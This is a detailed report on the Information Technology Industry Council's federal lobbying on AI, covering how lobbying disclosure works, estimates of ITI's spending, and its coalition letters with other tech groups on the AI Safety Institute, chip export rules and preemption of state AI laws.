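# The Information Technology Industry Council's lobbying spending on AI and its joint campaigns with other technology trade groups

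## What ITI is, who its allies are, and what lobbying law makes public

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association in Washington, D.C., a non-profit funded by technology companies' dues that represents their shared interests to government. Much of its recent work on artificial intelligence concerns preemption (federal law overriding state AI laws) and export controls (federal limits on foreign sales, here of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them). On both subjects, ITI often signs coalition letters, which are public letters to officials from several organisations. It also reports its federal lobbying every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995. These reports are public, but they give far less detail about money than about subjects and names.

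### From office machines to AI

ITI began in Chicago in 1916 as the National Association of Office Appliance Manufacturers. It became the Office Equipment Manufacturers Institute in 1929, put "business equipment" in its name in 1961 and "computer" in 1973, and took its present name in 1994. Jason Oxman is its president and chief executive. ITI (2026) describes itself as an international association with staff on four continents that promotes industry standards as well as public policy. It has long worked on standards, and it sponsors INCITS, a committee in which companies agree on technical standards for information technology.

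ITI's members work at nearly every stage of AI production. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that ITI represented 80 companies, including chip designers and manufacturers, leading AI laboratories, cloud providers and application developers. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, names Google, OpenAI and Nvidia as members, and Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) adds Amazon and Apple. ITI has also had members from well outside computing, including Toyota, Visa and the medical device maker Medtronic in early 2022.

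Companies that sell chips, companies that buy them for data centres and companies that train models in those data centres all pay for the same lobbying through ITI. Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, told the senators that regulating AI models affects how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan new data centres, which in turn affects the market for chips. He therefore warned against broad measures aimed at one layer of the industry.

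Dues are ITI's main source of money, according to a profile by the sustainable-finance library Altiorem. ITI donates to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists "ITIC" (the initials in ITI's web address) among donors of more than $10,000, along with several large technology companies.

ITI has an affiliate, the ITI Institute. Shaw (2026) calls ITI the Institute's parent organisation in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. The Institute says in papers filed with the Clerk of the House (2026), for a trip it ran for congressional staff, that it has section 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for charities, and that its mission is education about technology.

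### Six other groups

Six other associations appear often in the same AI debates.

TechNet describes itself as a bipartisan network of chief executives and other senior executives. It has fewer ties to hardware than ITI and lobbies heavily in state capitals as well as in Washington.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents internet, communications and technology companies. It goes to court more readily than ITI, and its website has separate centres for litigation and state policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, as leading the industry side of the preemption fight.

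BSA, also called The Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. Its interests are narrower than those of ITI, which has to reconcile the interests of software companies with those of chipmakers.

NetChoice represents online businesses and favours free markets and light regulation. It is best known for suing states over their internet laws, sometimes together with CCIA, as in the challenges to the Florida and Texas social media laws that reached the Supreme Court in 2024.

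Chamber of Progress is a centre-left group that a former Google executive set up to make the technology industry's case to Democrats. Despite the name, it is not connected to the US Chamber of Commerce.

The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every kind, not only technology companies. It has historically been closer to Republicans than to Democrats.

Some companies belong to more than one of these groups. OpenAI belongs to ITI, and TechNet has announced it as a member. TechNet also admitted Anthropic, which left ITI in September 2026 over chip export controls. Amazon, an ITI member, has long belonged to CCIA and NetChoice. Some of the associations also have standing ties with each other. The United States Information Technology Office (USITO, 2026), which follows technology policy in China, lists ITI and the US Chamber among the associations it represents.

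If five associations sign a coalition letter, a large company may belong to three or four of them, so the signatures do not represent five separate sets of companies. Members also do not necessarily agree with every letter their association signs, as Anthropic's exit from ITI shows.

### Who has to register

Congress first required lobbyists to register in 1946. The LDA repealed that law in 1995 and replaced it with a more detailed system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. A 2007 amendment created the current quarterly reporting schedule, which the Clerk of the House sets out in *Notices and Announcements*.

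The rules below come from the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate issue jointly. The guidance does not have the force of law. The US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the Act, with civil fines of up to $200,000 and, for corrupt violations, prison terms of up to five years.

An organisation has to register only if at least one person working for it is a "lobbyist" under the Act. A lobbyist is someone who is paid for the work, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for that employer or client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a "covered official" about matters such as legislation, regulations or federal programmes. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the planning,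 research and coordination behind them.

Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, and senior political appointees in the agencies. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a trade association can discuss a chip rule with a career export-control specialist at the Commerce Department without making a lobbying contact.

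The 20 per cent test can also leave lobbying unregistered. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 per cent of her time for that client on lobbying. The other spends 25 per cent but makes no lobbying contacts. Neither is a lobbyist under the Act, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much the client pays.

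Registration also depends on the amount of money involved. An organisation that lobbies through its own staff is exempt if its lobbying expenses are $16,000 or less in a quarter. An outside firm is exempt for any client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter. These thresholds took effect on January 1, 2025. According to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025), they were previously $14,000 and $3,000, and are adjusted for inflation every four years. The thresholds hardly matter for a group of ITI's size, but they can keep a small contract with an outside firm out of the records.

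Registrants first file a form called the LD-1, due within 45 days. The GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* describes two kinds of report that each registrant files after that. The LD-2 covers lobbying and is due 20 days after each quarter ends. The LD-203 covers political contributions and is due twice a year.

### What an LD-2 contains

In an LD-2, a trade association with in-house lobbyists gives:

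- its lobbying expenses for the quarter, as one amount;
- a code for each general issue area in which it lobbied, such as trade or science and technology;
- the specific issues under each code, with bill numbers where there are any;
- the houses of Congress and the federal agencies its lobbyists contacted;
- the names of the lobbyists active in each area.

The filer must also disclose certain foreign interests and any convictions its lobbyists have for bribery, fraud and similar crimes. The Clerk of the House considers bill numbers alone insufficient, since a member of the public should be able to learn from the report what the lobbying was about without looking up the bill.

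The reported amount is much less precise. If it is below $5,000, the association only ticks a box. From $5,000 up, the association gives a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, so $5,700 becomes $10,000. More important for AI, the association doesn't break the amount down by issue. Suppose it reports $500,000 for a quarter and lists tax, trade, cybersecurity and AI. The report would look the same whether it spent $400,000 of that on AI or $20,000.

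An entry for AI also does not show how much lobbying took place. One call about an AI bill and three months of daily meetings can produce the same line of text, so researchers measuring AI lobbying across Washington often count lobbyists instead. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites a count by the watchdog group Public Citizen, which found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26 per cent of the total, reported work on AI in 2025. The count indicates how widespread AI lobbying has become, but not how much was spent on it.

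An association's reports also show little about which members are behind its lobbying. The Act treats the association, not its members, as the client. The registration must name any organisation that pays more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and actively takes part in directing it. But the association need not name an organisation that its public website already lists as a member or contributor, unless that organisation plans or controls the lobbying in whole or in major part (roughly 20 per cent or more). A company could therefore sit on the committee that sets an association's AI strategy without being named in the filings.

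### Two definitions of lobbying

Organisations can count their expenses using the LDA's definitions or, if they qualify, those in the tax code. A box on the LD-2 shows which they picked.

| Box on the LD-2 | Whose definition | Who may use it | State and grassroots lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | The LDA | Any organisation with in-house lobbyists | Left out |
| Method B | Tax code, section 6033(b)(8) | Charities that report lobbying to the tax authorities | Included |
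| Method C | Tax code, section 162(e) | Companies, and most trade associations | Included |

Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to contact officials, for example through advertising. A group that picks a tax method must use it for the whole calendar year and may not subtract state or grassroots spending to get a purely federal figure.

Two associations could spend the same amount on lobbying Congress while one of them also campaigns against AI bills in a dozen state capitals. If that association uses Method C, its federal report will include the state campaigns and show a much larger total than the other's. If it uses Method A, its report will omit the state campaigns and the two totals will look alike. The tax definitions used in Method C also cover fewer executive branch officials, so a group using them may list fewer lobbyists and contacts even though its total is higher. The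 Clerk of the House acknowledges in the guidance that the two sets of rules "are not harmonized".

Two groups that both use Method A may still count their lobbying spending differently. One can have its staff track the share of their time spent on lobbying, while another can report the whole budget of its Washington office, plus the cost of any outside lobbyists and events that the office did not pay for. Under the guidance, both count as good-faith estimates. It is therefore usually safer to compare a group's spending with its own past spending than with another group's, provided that it has not changed its method.

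### Counting the same money twice

When an association with in-house lobbyists, such as ITI, hires an outside lobbying firm, both file reports. The firm reports its income from the association and names its own lobbyists. The association includes the fee in its own lobbying total, as the Clerk of the House requires, but does not name the firm's lobbyists.

If an association reports $400,000 for a quarter, including $60,000 paid to an outside firm, the firm reports that $60,000 too. Adding the two reports gives $460,000, although the association spent only $400,000. The association's own report gives the correct total, while the firm's report is useful for details such as who did the work and on which bills. But a client with no lobbyists on its staff files no LD-2 of its own, so the firms' reports are the only record, and adding them up is correct.

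Membership dues can also be counted more than once. A company that files its own LD-2 must include in its lobbying expenses the part of its dues that an association uses for lobbying. A dollar that Google pays to ITI for lobbying could therefore appear in Google's total, in ITI's total and, if ITI spends it on an outside firm, in that firm's income. Estimates of what "the tech industry" spends are too high if they add companies, associations and firms together.

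### What the reports leave out

Most state lobbying falls outside the LDA, and states have their own disclosure laws, with different forms and definitions. But a state lobbyist's work counts under the LDA if it was done to prepare material for federal lobbying. Totals calculated under the tax methods also include state spending, though the reports don't list it separately. The gap in federal disclosure is largest for groups such as TechNet, CCIA and NetChoice, which do much of their AI work in the states.

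The Act also exempts several kinds of communication from its definition of a lobbying contact, including comments that an agency invites through the Federal Register (the government's official journal), testimony at a congressional hearing, and articles or speeches for the general public. A trade association can therefore file long comments on a draft AI rule without having to list them under the LDA, though the comments usually appear in the agency's own public file.

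Whether research papers and events count as lobbying depends on their purpose. A paper that an association writes for general readers is not lobbying, but if its staff prepare the same research for meetings with senators' aides, their time is a lobbying expense. The cost of an event counts towards the total if the event supports lobbying. A policy conference may have other aims, and the organiser decides whether it counts. An association does not count lobbying by an affiliate that is a separate legal entity, so ITI's total need not include anything the ITI Institute spends. Trips for House staff must be disclosed, but under House ethics rules.

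A letter to a senator or a cabinet secretary is a written lobbying contact, and the staff time behind it counts as a lobbying expense. But the LD-2 report has no place for the letter's text, its date or the other groups that signed it. A coalition registers as a client only if it hires lobbyists, so associations that merely sign a letter together don't need to register as one. A reader of ITI's report might learn that its lobbyists contacted the Senate about export controls between July and September, but would need the letter to find out what ITI asked for and which groups joined it.

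## What ITI has spent, and how much can be tied to AI

ITI's reports do not divide its lobbying amount by subject, so no official figure for its AI lobbying exists. This report also does not include confirmed yearly totals for 2021 to 2026 or the accounting method behind them. Each LD-2 in the Senate's public database lists the amount and the method on its first page. The bills ITI named, the fees its outside firms reported, and the share of members' dues that went to lobbying are more informative.

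### AI bills in ITI's reports

AI appears in ITI's lobbying reports by mid-2017 at the latest. In its LD-2 report for April to June 2017 (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2017), ITI listed "Artificial intelligence" under the environment code, next to conflict minerals and the Energy Star efficiency programme, but named no AI bill. The placement may be a clerical error.

By early 2024, ITI was naming specific bills in its lobbying reports. Its report for January to March listed at least six on AI (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2024), and its report for October to December listed at least 15 (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2025). The House and Senate versions of a bill count as one here.

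| Issue area | January to March 2024 | October to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | None | NSF AI Education Act; LIFT AI Act; Expanding AI Voices Act; Workforce for AI Trust Act |
| Consumer issues | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability (AIRIA) Act | AIRIA Act |
| Government | Transparent Automated Governance Act; Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act | The same two; PREPARED for AI Act |
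| Science and technology | National AI Commission Act; CREATE AI Act; AI Literacy Act | CREATE AI Act; AI Literacy Act; Future of AI Innovation Act; Secure AI Act; AI Advancement and Reliability Act; AI Development Practices Act; Small Business AI Advancement Act |

Many of these bills would have given the government more to do on AI without placing new duties on companies. The CREATE AI Act, for example, would have set up shared computing resources for researchers. The AIRIA Act, however, would have required companies to report on their higher-risk AI systems. ITI's reports do not show which bills it supported, because the LD-2 has no space for a position.

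Under trade, ITI's report for the end of 2024 lists two bills that matter to AI companies but that a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss, because their titles do not mention AI. The Remote Access Security Act would have extended export controls to foreign customers who use American chips through the cloud. The ENFORCE Act would have strengthened the Commerce Department's power to control exports of AI systems.

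In that quarter ITI reported lobbying in at least 15 issue areas, including immigration and commercial space, and mentioned AI by name in four. The same eight staff lobbied on both science and technology and the federal budget, and six of them also worked on tax. An outsider therefore can't use the staff names to identify a separate AI team and estimate its cost.

### Outside firms and a small PAC

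ITI has used at least three outside lobbying firms since 2021. Tiber Creek Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2021) took effect on June 1, 2021, and describes the planned work only as "Issues related to the tech industry." The firm's first five lobbyists for ITI included former aides to Democrats such as Senator Amy Klobuchar and Republicans such as Senator Lindsey Graham.

Tiber Creek earned $50,000 a quarter from ITI from the end of 2022 to early 2024, according to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that compiles lobbying filings. That makes $200,000 for 2023. ProPublica puts the total since June 2021 at about $570,000, which fits $50,000 a quarter after a smaller payment for the first month.

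These fees covered far more than AI. Tiber Creek's report for ITI for the first quarter of 2024 had nine entries, two of which mentioned AI. One paired it with the internet of things, and the other included it in a long list with broadband, spectrum and cybersecurity. The only AI bill the firm named was the AIRIA Act, which it first listed at the end of 2023.

Tiber Creek Group still listed ITI as a client in June 2026, alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. The firm had also lobbied on AI for the Chamber's technology centre until April 2024, according to ProPublica. ITI and the Chamber were therefore paying the same firm to lobby on AI for a time, although the filings do not show that it lobbied for them jointly.

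Tiber Creek Group's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, is probably also for ITI. Six of its seven lobbyists had worked for ITI before, and several entries repeat the wording of earlier ITI filings. But the firm has other technology clients, so neither the link to ITI nor the fee is confirmed. The report covers AI, export controls, quantum computing and a new version of the Remote Access Security Act.

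ITI added a second firm soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect on February 15 and lists AI, export controls, tax and cybersecurity. Its seven lobbyists had worked for several members of Congress, all Republicans, including Mitch McConnell and Steve Scalise. ITI probably wanted better access to the party that now controlled Congress and the White House. Registrations do not include fees, and there is no confirmed amount for Fierce's later work.

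The third firm, GuidePost Strategies, has a client record for ITI dating from May 2021. Its fees, and whether it has worked on AI, are unconfirmed. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Information Technology Industry Council (ITI)* covers an engagement involving three hired lobbyists and mentions a 2021 bill on competition with China and the RESTRICT Act, on technology from foreign adversaries. Neither bill was mainly about AI.

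ITI also has a small political action committee (PAC), a fund for donations to election campaigns. According to ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Political Action Committee (Iti Pac)*, it raised $74,363 and spent $63,652 in the 2024 election cycle up to June 30. ITI paid Tiber Creek almost as much in a single quarter. The PAC's treasurer, Julia Massimino, is one of the eight lobbyists listed in ITI's reports from 2024.

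### What members' dues suggest

Companies generally can't deduct lobbying costs from their taxable income, so trade associations usually tell members what share of their dues was spent on lobbying, and some members publish the figure. The consulting company Accenture paid ITI $250,000 in its 2024 financial year, of which $43,750, or 17.5 per cent (rounded to 18 by Accenture), was spent on lobbying, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships*. The share was higher at two general business groups Accenture belonged to, the Business Roundtable (24 per cent) and the National Association of Manufacturers (25 per cent).

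ITI's dues revenue comes from its Form 990, the annual tax return of a non-profit. Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council* gives dues of $17,318,120 out of total revenue of $22,221,796. The total matches the 2024 figure in ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd*. If ITI used the same share of every member's dues for lobbying, the sum is:

$17,318,120 × 0.175 = about $3.03 million

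That would be roughly 14 per cent of the $21 million ITI spent in 2024. On this calculation, most of its budget went on things that do not count as lobbying for tax purposes.

The $3.03 million is calculated from one member's dues, and ITI has not reported it as a total. It could be checked against the lobbying amount in ITI's Form 990 and the sum of its four LD-2s for 2024, but neither figure is confirmed here. The Form 990 figure should be close because it uses the same tax definition of lobbying. The LD-2 sum should also be fairly close if ITI uses Method C, but it could be much lower under Method A, which excludes state and grassroots lobbying.

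Different reporting periods would cause smaller differences. ITI's financial year ends in November, according to Cause IQ, a database of non-profits. Accenture's ends in August, and LD-2s follow the calendar year. Associations may also tell members the lobbying share before they know their final costs. A modest gap would therefore not be evidence that ITI had left lobbying out of its reports.

ITI's revenue rose by about 49 per cent in six years, before adjusting for inflation, from the $14,956,835 that Siviq's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd* gives for the financial year to November 2018. AI became a higher priority for ITI over the same period, but so did tariffs, chip subsidies and trade with China, and the revenue figures don't show how much each contributed to the growth.

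### ITI beside its allies and members

The US Chamber of Commerce reported more federal lobbying than any other organisation in 2025, according to Legis1's *Lobbying organizations*, a compilation of disclosure reports. Company totals for the same year come from the news site Raw Story and *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

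| Organisation | Link to ITI | Reported federal lobbying, 2025 | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | Frequent ally | $71.2 million | Legis1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Member | $16.62 million | Issue One |
| Nvidia | Member | $4.95 million | Issue One |
| OpenAI | Member | Just under $3 million | Raw Story |

This report has no confirmed 2025 lobbying totals for ITI, TechNet, CCIA, BSA, NetChoice or Chamber of Progress. If the calculation from Accenture's dues is about right, ITI spends roughly as much on lobbying as OpenAI and far less than Google. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's total is a poor measure of its spending on AI, because it lobbies on everything from tax to labour law.

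AI companies' spending on lobbying has continued to rise. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company.

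Totals for the whole industry depend heavily on who is included. *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025), a report for Public Citizen, put technology lobbying at $314 million in the first three quarters of 2025. The headline figure in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) is about a third of that. Claypool used two broad industry categories from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. They include Samsung, eBay and trade associations such as the Entertainment Software Association, so the total may count some dues twice.

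Figures for single companies can also conflict. Claypool gives Alphabet $10.4 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Issue One gives it $16.62 million for the full year, which would mean Alphabet spent $6.3 million in the fourth quarter, about 80 per cent more than its average for the other three. The two tallies probably count its filings differently. Legis1 notes that publishers treat subsidiaries and outside firms differently, and that organisations later amend their reports.

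### Counting lobbyists

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) searched five years of lobbying data for lobbyists who had reported work on AI. It counted 3,570 in 2025 and found that AI lobbying had grown by 265 per cent in three years. Moore reports that by 2025 only the federal budget, tax and health care drew more lobbying activity.

The count includes lobbyists for industries outside technology, such as health care, finance, media and defence. Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 lobbyists and 200 corporate clients. Public Citizen describes the 1,448 as 30 per cent of all AI lobbyists, although 1,448 is about 41 per cent of 3,570. The industry breakdown probably counts some people with clients in several industries more than once.

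Such a count would include all eight of ITI's science and technology lobbyists at the end of 2024, even though they also worked on the budget. The method can also miss people, such as a lobbyist who reported only the Remote Access Security Act.

### The dispute over industry spending

Watchdog groups argue that this spending has helped keep AI largely unregulated. Public Citizen points out that Congress had passed no meaningful AI regulation by early 2026, although polls had shown for years that the public favoured it. Claypool links the industry's money to the campaign to override state AI laws, which he says protect people from deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination.

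Issue One complains more broadly about access. In *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*, it counted $41.8 million in lobbying by 11 large companies and their leading trade associations in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. Alix Fraser, its vice president of advocacy, said the industry's influence campaign had "burrowed deep into Washington", according to its *Press releases*.

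These figures show that the industry has a lot of money to spend, but they are weaker evidence of what the spending achieved. The reports cover lobbying on every subject, and Claypool's widest total, more than $1.1 billion, is mostly political donations. Elon Musk alone gave nearly a third of it. Companies also have a simpler reason to lobby more, which is that Congress has more AI bills before it. POGO cites a count of at least 99 in the current Congress, about half meant to reduce harm from AI.

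POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic, one of the three companies in its spending total, has argued for tighter controls on chip exports. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

ITI responds to calls for tougher rules by discussing the rules' effects more than the money spent opposing them. Flynn told the Senate that rules for one part of the AI industry can disrupt others. That is a reason for lawmakers to hear from companies across the industry, but it does not answer the watchdogs' complaint that companies can pay for far more of lawmakers' attention than the people AI might harm can.

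## Joint letters on AI from 2023 to 2025: safety institute, chip rules and state laws

ITI signed at least six joint letters on AI to federal officials between July 2023 and January 2025. Four asked for public money or legal backing for AI research and testing, and two opposed new controls on chip exports. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws later in 2025, ITI and its allies mostly wrote separately, although they wanted much the same thing.

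The table shows which of the seven groups signed each of the main joint letters. NetChoice signed none. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a federal agency that develops voluntary technical standards.

| Date | Sent to | Subject | Signers among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Science and commerce committee leaders | Computing for AI researchers | ITI, TechNet, BSA, Chamber of Progress, US Chamber |
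| April 23, 2024 | Appropriations committee leaders | NIST's AI funding | ITI, BSA |
| July 29, 2024 | Science and commerce committee leaders | AI Safety Institute | ITI, BSA |
| October 21, 2024 | House and Senate leaders | AI Safety Institute | ITI, BSA, TechNet |
| December 20, 2024 | White House chief of staff and national security adviser | Chip exports | ITI, TechNet, CCIA |
| January 13, 2025 | President Biden | Chip exports | ITI |
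| March 10, 2025 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | NIST's AI work | TechNet, CCIA |
| June 9, 2025 | Senate leaders | Moratorium on state AI rules | US Chamber |

### Research computing and the AI Safety Institute

The 2023 letter had the widest support among the seven groups. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter for NAIRR Authorization* (2023), 14 organisations asked Congress to authorise a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared computing power and data. They argued that smaller developers and universities could not afford to build large models, since training OpenAI's GPT-3 could cost as much as $4 million. The proposal put no new duties on companies, which probably made it easy to support. In October 2024 TechNet was still asking Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, the bill to set up the resource.

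BSA helped lead the next letter, which the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced in April 2024. More than 80 organisations asked Congress to give NIST the $48 million it had requested for AI research, standards and testing. They included OpenAI and Microsoft as well as Public Citizen, which often criticises the industry. A year later Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer group, was still asking for almost the same amount. By then Congress had kept in place an earlier cut of more than 10 per cent in NIST's budget.

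ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, led the two letters on the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had set up the institute within NIST to study and test advanced AI systems. No law required it to exist, so a later administration could close it.

The first letter went to committee leaders in July 2024, days before the Senate Commerce Committee was due to consider a bill on the institute. More than 45 organisations signed it. They argued that voluntary standards would make it less risky for businesses to adopt AI, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024).

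In October, ITI and ARI (2024) wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate, asking them to establish the institute in law before the end of the year. They warned that the United States might otherwise let other countries write the rules for AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the letter, but Nvidia did not. AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also signed.

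In the October letter, ITI cited two bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, as the basis for the law it wanted. Its lobbying report for that quarter lists both bills without stating ITI's position on them.

Ten days later TechNet (2024) wrote to the same leaders on its own. It endorsed both bills but asked for "full federal preemption" of state AI laws, saying it was tracking 473 state AI bills, up from 69 in 2023. ITI and ARI had not mentioned state laws. Doing so would probably have lost them signatures, since ARI, Public Knowledge and several other signers opposed preemption the following year.

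Congress had not passed either bill by the end of 2024. In May 2025 the institute still depended on a provision that let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on it. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A letter from Senator Budd (2026) cites CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

ITI did not sign the March 2025 letter on NIST, sent while the new administration was considering changes to the agency's staff and programmes. In i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), eight organisations, including ARI, CCIA and TechNet, warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that cuts to NIST would hurt the American AI industry. They stressed that NIST's AI work had begun in Trump's first term, and they did not mention the Safety Institute. ITI's absence is weak evidence that it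 disagreed, because it had asked Congress to strengthen NIST five months earlier.

### The campaign against the AI diffusion rule

In late 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, was preparing worldwide limits on AI chips that became known as the AI diffusion rule. The closest US allies would face few limits, a large middle group that included India, Brazil and Israel would face caps, and countries such as China and Russia would get no chips. BIS planned to issue it as an interim final rule, which can take effect without the usual public comment.

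ITI, TechNet, CCIA and two other associations objected to the rule on December 20, before BIS had published it. In SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), they argued that countries facing caps would turn to Chinese suppliers. They also doubted that the caps could work, because exporters would have to add up worldwide sales, including those of foreign competitors, to comply, and BIS lacked the staff to run a global licensing system.

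Oxman then sent his own letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on January 7, 2025. He asked her to issue a proposed rule instead so that companies could comment first, according to Freifeld's *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*.

BIS published the rule on January 13. That day, ITI and five other associations wrote to President Biden, asking him to stop issuing last-minute rules on AI and chips. None of ITI's six usual allies signed the letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025). The other five associations represented manufacturers, exporters and the chip industry. The signers objected mainly to the procedure, including the lack of consultation and the decision to leave any mistakes for the next administration to fix. They also objected to a second planned rule, on the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips.

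TechNet (2025) took a softer line when it wrote alone to Lutnick in March. It asked the new administration to review the rule and keep some parts, such as exemptions for small purchases. It also wanted to close loopholes in existing controls and suggested Huawei-style sanctions on Chinese AI.

BIS began to rescind the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The administration gave much the same reason as the associations, that the rule would hurt American chipmakers abroad. It's unclear whether the associations' letters influenced the decision, because Trump had already revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and companies such as Oracle had campaigned against the chip rule themselves.

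ITI wrote alone again on September 8, 2025, this time to congressional leaders about several bills:

- The GAIN AI Act would have made chip sellers serve American customers before buyers in countries such as China. ITI opposed it, saying it would overload BIS and help Chinese competitors.
- The Chip Security Act would have required tracking of American chips. ITI opposed the current version and asked for a study of the technology first.
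- ITI asked for narrower wording, at the least, in the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on cloud access to chips.

ITI (2025) supported a $122 million budget increase for BIS to enforce existing controls. It also told Congress that the letter reflected its members' collective opinion and "not the position of any one company".

The next day Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which had worked with ITI on the Safety Institute issue, urged the Senate to keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate kept it in that October, but Congress left it out of the final law.

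### The 2025 fight over state AI laws

On May 13, 2025, a House committee added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules to a large tax and spending bill. CCIA (2025) welcomed the moratorium the same day. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22.

The Senate planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but is limited to budget matters. Senator Ted Cruz's version therefore required states to accept the moratorium to receive certain federal broadband funds (Cantwell, 2025, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). A later draft also offered $500 million for an optional state AI programme.

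The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) organised the main business letter for the moratorium, dated June 9. The other national signers were the Meat Institute and associations for oil producers, wholesalers, food equipment makers and career colleges. State and local chambers of commerce made up nearly all the rest. The list of signers fit the Chamber's argument that a moratorium would help ordinary businesses, not only large technology companies.

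ITI, by contrast, emphasised the funding. In the excerpt from its statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, ITI backed the $500 million for AI infrastructure and "a predictable national framework". It urged senators to prioritise the AI provision but did not mention the provision's moratorium, which the Chamber endorsed by name on the same page.

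The other technology groups varied in how firmly they supported the moratorium. NetChoice wrote its own letter urging the Senate to keep it. BSA (2025) was more guarded, describing the moratorium as an attempt to deal with "a worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws. TechNet praised a compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn that cut the moratorium to five years and added exceptions, including for laws protecting children and artists. That August, Kouri Marshall, Chamber of Progress's director of state government relations, criticised state regulation in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025), saying lawmakers should be "inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state".

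The compromise did not win over opponents. J.B. Branch said in Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new language "fixes nothing". Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), Daniel Castro, director of its Center for Data Innovation, called the vote a "major setback" for American leadership in AI.

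### ITI's call for a national framework and Trump's order

In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public which rules were holding back AI. ITI, TechNet, CCIA and the US Chamber sent separate comments.

ITI asked the administration to work with Congress on a single risk-based federal AI standard that would override state rules. It also wanted changes to policies on privacy, copyright, medical devices and government purchasing, according to *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (Smith, 2025). It wanted agencies to revisit older policies, including the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made under Biden.

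House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill in November. More than 290 state lawmakers and over 250 organisations wrote to Congress to oppose this. By December 2 the attempt had apparently failed. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

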